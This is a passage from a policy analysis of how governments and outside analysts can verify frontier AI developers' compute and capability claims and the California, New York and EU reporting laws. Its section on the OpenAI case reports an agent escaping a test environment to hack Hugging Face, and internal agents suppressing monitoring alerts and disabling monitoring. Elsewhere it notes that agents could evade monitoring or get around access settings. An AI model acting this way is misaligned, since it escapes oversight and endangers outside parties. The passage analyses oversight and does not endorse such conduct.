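Kaplan's statement is a company's account of its own models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) put it in the subheading, attributed to Kaplan, without an outside check. Anthropic has some reason to want people to believe it, since efficiency impresses investors and a model below 10^26 is exempt from any rule that uses that threshold. It also has a reason to keep quiet, because rivals could learn from the statement that they can build strong models more cheaply than they may have thought. An inspector checking the statement would need records of every stage of training for each model, and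 some assurance that the company had left none out.

Nesov points out that the statement, because it is qualified by "most", is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If so, a rule with the 2023 threshold would still have covered the company's strongest models, but it would have missed others that were also at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

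Kaplan's charts also include three models that Anthropic has not released, dated August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The public learned of these models because Anthropic decided to plot them, and BIS's rule would have required notice of them only if a training run had exceeded 10^26 operations.

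### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning and that a developer can shift the measured loss by changing how it trains or tests the model. A limit on loss could also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

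According to oaoage, Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. A related proposal, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, would track how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor these figures.

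Kaplan's measures are closer than training compute to what a regulator wants to know, but they are harder to verify. Training compute leaves traces outside a company's own reports, such as chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills. Capability scores depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities, and a model's awareness that it is being tested can distort a test of whether it evades monitoring. Even the company can only estimate how much AI speeds up its research.

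Pretraining loss is easier to verify than any of these if the regulator has the model and chooses the text, because the regulator can repeat the measurement. But a developer could still manipulate the result. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be better than none, though worse than other ways of slowing development.

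### The case for a threshold

Compute thresholds can be justified even if the number of operations isn't a good measure of danger. A threshold takes little effort to apply, a company can apply it before training ends, and the government only needs it to decide where to look more closely.

BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year strongly supports the argument that reporting is a small burden. The timing argument is also strong, because a company that books months of computing knows roughly how many operations it has planned before there is a model to test. Staged training makes this harder because the company may add further stages later. A rule could address that by requiring a report when a model's cumulative operations cross the reporting threshold.

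The argument that a threshold only triggers closer inspection is weaker. Inspection can easily correct the mistake of flagging a harmless model, but nobody inspects a dangerous model that the threshold misses, so that mistake goes uncorrected. Kaplan's statement suggests that the 10^26 threshold now misses dangerous models at the frontier.

backslashN takes this as very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because developers with smaller, unmonitored ones might soon train dangerous models. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. In Nesov's example, a Fable model took 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods have since tripled efficiency, so matching it would still take 10^26. This is a fair reply, but it buys little time. At sixfold a year, efficiency triples in about seven months, and after that a model of the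 same ability falls below the line.

The order told the Commerce Department to update the threshold as needed. The department would first have had to decide whether the threshold was meant to cover the largest developers or to catch a particular dangerous capability. BIS expected that its updates might limit the number of additional companies covered, which suggests that it would have raised the threshold as training runs grew, keeping attention on the largest developers. To keep catching a particular dangerous capability, the department would have had to lower the threshold about sixfold a year, and many more small developers would have had to report each year.

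Reporting by cluster avoids part of this problem. A company with enough machines to compete at the frontier would cross a cluster threshold however efficiently it trained each model, and the government could then ask about all of its models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the order required cluster owners who trained no model above that line to report only the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Even a broader order would miss a developer whose cluster is too small to report but large enough to train a dangerous model.

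## Outside estimates of what a laboratory has built

A large training run needs a building full of chips, with power and cooling, so a frontier developer can't easily hide its hardware even if it says nothing about its models. Analysts use evidence of these facilities to estimate how much computing a developer has and how much it could have used on one model. Epoch AI publishes its methods and error ranges so others can check its reasoning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis also models data centres from satellite images, but sells its data centre model to companies.

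### From satellite images to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find a site and estimate its size. They start from news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Commercial images at 30 centimetres per pixel or better show individual fans.

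The fans are useful because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. On one Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the site implied almost exactly the same figure.

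The analysts then convert cooling into power for computing equipment, and power into chips. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of servers and networking, so 145 megawatts can run about 100,000 of them. Companies normally need local permits for the pollution from diesel backup generators, and these permits provide a second estimate. Six estimates for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, based on different evidence, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

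Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its estimates of computing power at a site are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but larger errors do happen. Its analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI's cooling model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans.

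Epoch AI's database also lacks some sites. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Chip sales figures help to fill the gap because they include chips installed at the missing sites. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing capacity of 2 million H100s.

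### Whose chips they are

Even a perfect estimate of a site may not reveal who uses it, because developers often rent computing under secret contracts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore combines site data with company disclosures, leaks and press reports. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed total power capacity that the company was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

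The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch AI's estimate relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. OpenAI is a rival and may have had reasons to distort the figure, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error and arrived at 1.19 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Other evidence only partly supports this estimate. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, but had about 75% as much power according to the memo. Cheaper chips, or growth late in the year, could explain the difference. The estimate is consistent with Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana where about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips run, mostly or entirely for Anthropic.

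Google DeepMind's computing is even harder to estimate, because Google owns its chips and also uses them for search, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's AI computing between 32% and 67%, and acknowledges that this estimate involves significant guesswork.

Job advertisements show what a company is working on, but very little about how far it has got. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings by OpenAI and Anthropic. In one count, Epoch AI found ten OpenAI roles for improving its coding product, Codex, and five at Anthropic for improving Claude Code. Both companies were already known to care about coding, so a sudden burst of hiring in a new field would be more informative.

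### From a fleet to one training run

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and trains a model for 90 days. Chips never sustain their peak speed, because they wait for data and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% of the peak as typical for large runs. At 35%, the run would take

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

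That is well above the old US reporting threshold of 10^26. But the developer also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments. If it used only 30% of its chips for this run, the total falls to about 8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

Even with a good chip count, an analyst has to guess the other inputs. The table gives an illustrative range for each input and the possible error in either direction from the middle of that range.

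| Input | Plausible range | Error either way |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 71,000 to 140,000 | 1.4 times |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 30% to 50% | 1.3 times |
| Length of the run | 60 to 120 days | 1.4 times |
| Share of the chips used for the run | 10% to 100% | 3.2 times |

If these errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of about 3.6 in either direction, so the estimate runs from roughly 2.5 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^26 operations. Learning the exact number of chips would reduce the factor only to 3.4, while learning what share of them worked on the run would reduce it to 1.7. Better satellite images therefore add little once an analyst has a reasonably good count of the chips.

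Financial records give some idea of how much of a company's spending on computing goes into the models it releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs that produced their released models. The final runs took 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies, come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The comparison covers only three companies because reliable spending data is scarce.

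These percentages are averages over about a year, so an analyst can't put them directly into the formula. A run that uses 10% of a year's research computing in three months takes 40% of the research chips during those months. Research chips are also only part of the fleet. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers.

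The rest of the research spending matters more for unreleased models because it pays for training them, along with experiments and synthetic data. At OpenAI it was about 90% of research computing, and the accounts don't show how much went into any particular model.

### Working backwards from a released model

Analysts have more information once a developer releases a model. Epoch AI's preferred method is to count the training operations directly, which requires knowing the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Frontier developers now rarely publish either number. The count may also miss reinforcement learning, which used to matter less. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act.

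Analysts can also infer training compute from test scores. They take models whose compute is known, fit a curve relating compute to the score on each benchmark, and use it to estimate how much compute a new model's scores would normally require. This assumes that the new model was trained about as efficiently as the others. If its developer has found a more efficient way to train, the analyst will mistake the improvement for extra compute. For example, Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index with nearly identical pretraining loss, so attributing the gains to larger pretraining runs would have been wrong.

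Epoch AI gives each of its estimates a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Estimates that rest almost entirely on guesses about hardware and training time are usually speculative, and so is the estimate for GPT-4. A speculative estimate of 10^26 operations covers about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, which is too wide for a regulator to determine whether a company has crossed a threshold. The range in the table is narrower only because the example assumes the analyst knows whose chips they are and how fast they run.

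### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Leaked information had already described a new tier of Anthropic models, called Capybara, that was larger and more capable than its Opus models. Anthropic later disclosed that its staff had been able to use an early version of Mythos since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

Days before the announcement, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a guess at the model's training compute. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put it at around 10^27 operations, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing. After further thought Greenblatt lowered this to perhaps 5 × 10^26 and gave the calculation. Project Rainier had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in November 2025, which could perform 1.7 × 10^27 operations a month at peak speed. If a third of them trained the model for three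 months at 30% of peak, the total is

1.7 × 10^27 × 3 × 1/3 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^26 operations.

The "third" is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. The whole site would give 1.5 × 10^27 and a tenth of it 1.5 × 10^26. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic trained the model with 8-bit numbers. Trainium2 chips do about half as many operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so using those instead could halve the total. Greenblatt also didn't know whether Anthropic had used this site, since the company rents Google's and Nvidia's chips too. A commenter on the post assumed 300 megawatts of chips at 40% of peak and got 1.3 × 10^27, two and a half times Greenblatt's revised figure. The two estimates differ because Greenblatt and the commenter chose different values for things that only Anthropic knew.

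After the announcement, analysts could look at test scores. Anthropic had published a chart of its capability index without the numbers, so Greenblatt had Claude measure the distances on it in pixels. This gave Mythos a score of about 161, against about 153 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The index had been rising by roughly 15.6 points a year, so a gain of 8 points was about six months' progress. Greenblatt estimated the real gain at about eight months, to allow for improvements that the benchmarks missed. A commenter suggested that Mythos would score 163 or 164 on Epoch AI's public index, but Greenblatt pointed out that the two indexes use different benchmarks, so their scores aren't comparable.

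Analysts could measure the jump much better than they could explain it. Greenblatt had expected larger or better pretraining to drive most of the gain. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to its researchers' work, not to help from AI, but withheld the details because rivals could use them. Mythos cost $25 per million input tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6. This suggested a larger model, though a company short of computing power might also charge more. Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend. That is consistent with size explaining part of the jump, but outsiders would see the same pattern if Anthropic had a new method that it had not yet applied to Opus.

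In December Kaplan said most of the year's Claude models were below 10^26 operations, but Mythos may be an exception, so the statement neither confirms nor refutes Greenblatt's figure. It did change analysts' expectations of future models. In the discussion started by backslashN, Nesov cut a forecast for Anthropic's next large pretraining run from 6 × 10^27 operations to about 1.5 × 10^27, partly by assuming 16-bit numbers. An estimate that changes this much because of one statement from a developer can hardly serve as a check on that developer.

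Anthropic had corrected an outsider before, in March 2025, when it contacted a writer about a published piece to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). At $2 an hour for an H100, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the two statements are at least consistent.

### Possible runs and hidden ones

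Outside estimates are useful for checking whether a claimed run was physically possible. If Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's fleet is right, a run of 10^27 8-bit operations at 30% of peak speed would have occupied about 18% of the fleet for 90 days. Even at the bottom of the estimate's range, the run would have taken only 26%. Anthropic could therefore have trained Mythos on that scale, though this doesn't show that it did. A company with 5,000 chips of the kind in the earlier example would need about 18 years for 10^27 operations, so a regulator could safely reject a claim that it had finished such a run in a year.

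These estimates can't confirm that a company has declared all its models. An undeclared run of 10^26 operations would have needed less than 2% of Anthropic's fleet for 90 days. The true fleet could be about 30% smaller or 45% larger than Epoch AI's estimate, so the estimate is too imprecise to reveal such a run. As fleets grow, a run of a given size becomes even easier to hide.

A regulator who watches only the well-known laboratories would also miss a lot of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest does ordinary work such as choosing advertisements, but a less prominent developer could rent some of it.

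Hardware is even weaker evidence of what a model can do, because better training methods aren't visible from outside a data centre. Someone has to test the model to learn whether it can find flaws in browsers or help with a biological weapon.

### What governments could add

An intelligence agency would be most useful abroad, where companies may publish no permits and a regulator can't demand records. It could photograph sites more often and measure their heat, as Epoch AI occasionally does with drone images. Heat shows whether a data centre is running, and the pattern over time might show what it is doing. A training run keeps many chips busy for weeks, while customers' demand rises and falls during the day. But if a developer fills the quiet hours with experiments, the two become harder to tell apart. An agency could learn much more from people inside a company than from images of its sites,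 as the leaks about Mythos and Anthropic's power supply suggest.

A regulator with subpoena power could directly check the share of chips that worked on each run, which is the largest source of error. Companies use scheduling software to assign chips to jobs, and its logs normally record how many chips each job had and for how long. A dishonest company could alter its logs. However, OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their computing, according to Epoch AI, so a regulator could compare their records with those of Amazon, Microsoft and other suppliers. A developer would then have to persuade another company to falsify its records too. Google DeepMind uses chips that belong to its parent company, so the same comparison would offer much less protection.

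Anthropic has proposed publishing how it allocates its computing, which would supply much of the missing information without a subpoena. The figures would still come from the company, however. Even accurate logs show only that a job used certain chips, so confirming what the job was may require inspectors to sample chips on site.

Outside monitoring is cheap by the industry's standards. Ten analysts at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, and commercial images might add a few hundred thousand dollars. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion. Outside monitoring also takes none of the developers' time and doesn't need their permission. Subpoenas would cost more, mainly for lawyers and for engineers to interpret the logs, so a regulator could use outside estimates to decide which companies' records to demand first.

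## The reporting laws of California, New York and the European Union

A government can order a developer to report what it has built, which outsiders can only estimate. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring such reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026.

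The California and New York laws clearly cover models that a company never sells, but they give the authorities little power to check what the company reports. The European Commission has much stronger powers, but a company can argue that the European law doesn't apply to a model it uses only internally.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which a model is covered | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
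| When the authority hears about internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | When the model goes on the market |
| Power in the law to test a model | None | None | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

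### What California's law covers

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it plans to release the model. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages, as it might have tried to do under the proposed federal rule.

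Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from that internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

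The word "any" leaves a gap like the one in Biden's order, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. It may then be breaking its own framework, which the law requires it to follow, but the company wrote that framework and decided how often to assess its models. A one-page summary saying the risk is low could satisfy the duty.

The threshold leaves a larger gap because, by Kaplan's account, it misses most of the Claude models released in 2026, and it would also miss an internal model trained at the same scale. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered, which is hard when coverage depends on a count of training operations.

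### How California can check a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the safety incident reports it receives, but the law doesn't require it to review the summaries on internal use. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the law has no clause for passing the summaries to the Attorney General, though it has one for sharing incident reports with other agencies. No one in the state government has express power to inspect a company's records or test its models.

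The state relies instead on a ban on false statements. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company reports that its internal model can't give expert-level help with a biological weapon, but better prompts later show that it can. The statement was false, but the company could defend it as an honest conclusion from its tests. To win, the Attorney General would probably need the test records to show that the company knew the statement was false or stopped testing unreasonably early.

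Many statements about unreleased models fall outside the ban. It would be hard to show that Google DeepMind's two accounts of how much AI speeds up its research were about catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A company that exaggerates its model's skill at mathematics to impress investors isn't making a statement about catastrophic risk, although securities law may apply.

Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't entitle the state to read the original, but because companies must keep it, it should still exist if an investigator demands it later.

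An earlier draft of California's law would have required outside auditors to check every year, starting in 2030, whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The law as enacted only requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

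### The OpenAI case

California has already investigated a frontier developer, using powers outside SB 53. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the incident did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. With one exception, the duty covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm.

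The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This kind of incident may matter more for internal models than the others on the list. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes OpenAI's later disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report this to the state depends on whether the agents were deceptive and how much the episode raised the risk. OpenAI makes that judgement first, and the state sees the evidence only if OpenAI reports the incident or an investigator asks for it.

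At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that Attorney General Rob Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation. SB 53 has no inspection clause, but California's government code gives the Attorney General a general power to demand documents and testimony. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Boone reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance under state law and wants a court to order changes and take any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has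 identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

A lawsuit can be a powerful check because it lets the state demand internal records and question staff under oath. But Bonta opened this investigation after an outside company was hacked. A quarterly summary that wrongly described an internal model as safe would not by itself give the state a reason to investigate.

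### New York's amended law

Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says that the first version let state officials read companies' unredacted safety protocols and required an independent auditor to examine compliance every year. The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, contains neither provision. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that the amendment brought the law closer to California's, with the same thresholds for computing and revenue.

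The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of that amendment, also copies California's ban on false statements and its duty to summarise assessments of internal use, but it differs in ways that could matter a lot for verification. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and developers need the office's agreement to submit summaries on a schedule other than every three months. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

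A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office. The contents listed in the law are mostly names, addresses and owners, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". The office can write rules that require further reports. It could probably use these powers to demand a list of a company's internal models, the computing power each one uses and the conditions of each safety test, without a new law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. New York's office would still depend on what the company chose to send, since the act gives it no express right to enter the company or run a model. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for false information in the disclosure statement, about one minute's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million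 a year.

New York's AI oversight office has had little time to prepare. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September. By mid-November the office had opened registration for developers, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Neither the office nor the unit can punish a breach before the act takes effect in January.

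The two states could also check their reports against each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Comparing reports would expose a company that told New York about a model but left it out of its summary to California, though not one that sent both states the same false report.

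### Whether the EU's law covers internal models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The training run in the earlier example, on 100,000 chips at 35% of peak speed, passes the threshold after just over three days. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is exempt from both American laws but well above the European threshold.

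The act regulates companies that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there commercially, whether for payment or free. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a separate article exempts research, testing and development before that point. A company could train a model, use it for a year to write code and generate training data, and claim that all of this was research.

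The Commission could respond that the duties cover some models used only internally. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act, states that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This suggests that the duties do apply when the internal use is essential to a product. If a private model generated most of the training data for a chatbot that the company sells, that use was arguably essential to the chatbot.

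The company could reply that "essential" applies more narrowly, to something like a private model that screens every customer's request. It could add that a recital helps courts interpret the articles but can't override them. The company probably has the better argument if the model is used only in research, and the Commission probably does if the model runs as part of a commercial service. A model that mainly helps to build other models is the hardest case and matters most for claims about pace.

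The Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers internal use before release, but only for models intended for the market. The code is voluntary, and companies use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, including its development before release, with lighter evaluations at points such as when training reaches a given amount of compute. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run, so these commitments cover internal use between training and release. But the code explains how to meet the act's duties and can't extend them to a model that the act exempts.

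The code's reporting deadline weakens it further. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a full report on a model by the time they place it on the market. Charnock and colleagues point out that the report must describe how the company has used the model, including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The AI Office could therefore learn a good deal about a model's internal use, but only after much of that use has taken place. If the company never releases the model, it does not have to submit this report.

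The AI Office may still find out about a private model through a public one. Companies must document where a marketed model's training data came from, and under the act's recitals, the computing used to generate synthetic data counts towards the 10^25 threshold. If a company sells a small model trained on a large private model's output, the AI Office can ask where that output came from. This works only if the private model contributed to something the company sells.

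### What the Commission can demand

When the act does apply, Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the act obliges a company to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts, and it may request access to the model through the company's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code.

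These powers address several weaknesses of company reports. The AI Office can choose its own questions, try harder than the company did to draw out a dangerous ability, and compare the results with what the company reported. It can fine a company for refusing access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with €40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, so it risks a much larger penalty for a false answer than it would in California. By early December 2026 the Commission had been able to impose these fines for only four months, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

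How much an evaluation finds may depend on the access the AI Office asks for. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They then trained a second network to detect the substitution. Detection depended on access to the classifiers' internal layers, and the early layers helped most. In a separate task, measuring whether a classifier treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing helped more than internal access. The classifiers were tiny compared with a frontier model, so the figures won't apply to one. But a regulator has to fear a similar trick, in which a company passes off a safer model's answers as those of the model under examination. The AI Office might miss this if it tested only through the company's interface, and Article 92 allows it to ask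 for more access.

The AI Office can ask a company whether a stronger model exists and fine it for a false answer. But neither article provides for searching the company's offices or computers, so the AI Office has to learn from someone else that the answer was false.

### What a checkable report would contain

Because the laws leave the contents of a report on internal use largely open, Charnock and colleagues suggest questions it could answer, such as which tasks the models do, whether they usually run for seconds, hours or days without human direction, how many employees have access to them, and how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards. They also propose that companies report benchmark scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A fixed quarterly report can arrive too late. For example, the six weeks between the first internal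 use of Mythos and its announcement could fall entirely between two reports.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose ways to measure how far AI research has been automated. They consider four measures especially suitable for confidential reporting to governments: how much AI is used in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert oversight, how a company allocates its computing power, and how much of its research spending goes to capital, such as computing, instead of staff. They warn that no single measure is reliable and recommend using several together. For example, if a company relies on AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in the AI's work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

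Even an informative measure can be hard for a regulator to check. The table compares the records that could confirm some of the measures the two papers propose.

| Item in the report | Record that could confirm it | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing that each internal model uses | Scheduling logs and cloud bills | A hidden model could run under another job's name |
| Share of changes to the training code that a human expert reviews | A random sample of the code's revision history | Reviewers may approve changes they have barely read |
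| Spending on computing compared with staff | Audited accounts | Chip prices change the ratio even if automation doesn't |
| What AI agents have permission to do | Access settings on the company's systems | Agents may find a way around the settings |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert oversight | Monitoring logs | A company that monitors less will find fewer attempts |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Survey answers only | Staff may misjudge the effect |

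Although the last item is the easiest to collect, it is the hardest to confirm. Charnock and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, whose staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity when using Mythos Preview. A regulator could check that staff gave those answers, but not that the answers were right. Chan and colleagues suggest randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI, which would give better evidence but take much more effort.

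An inspector could, for example, cheaply test a claim about the share of code changes that humans review. Suppose a company reports that experts review 95% of the changes to its training code, and an inspector draws 300 changes at random from the revision history. If the report is accurate, about 15 of them will lack a review, give or take about four. Finding 30 would be strong evidence that the report was wrong. At 20 minutes per change and an assumed $200 an hour, the check would cost $20,000. It works only if the inspector draws the sample, because the company could pick changes that had been reviewed.

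A checkable report would also need to identify each model, preferably with a cryptographic commitment to its weights, so that an inspector could later confirm which checkpoint the company had tested. It would list every model above a stated size, including those the company had stopped using, and give the prompts, tools, computing time and number of attempts behind each test result. The company would have to keep the underlying logs. New York could require most of this by rule, but California would probably have to amend its law.

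### Proposals for stronger checks

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill of July 2026, would add federal checking powers. Goyal and colleagues note that federal legislation has proposed audit requirements for frontier companies, but their experiments suggest that requiring audits isn't enough. A bill also has to specify how much access, data and computing the auditor gets. OpenAI decided this in the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The three researchers who carried it out say they spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

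Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This rule would apply directly to internal deployment, so it would need better verification than any of the three existing laws provides. An inspector would have to know when the model became available, when staff first used it for research, and whether it was "much stronger" than the last one. An evaluator inside the company could find the first two in access logs. The third depends on capability tests, and a company wanting to avoid the wait would have a reason to test its new model badly.

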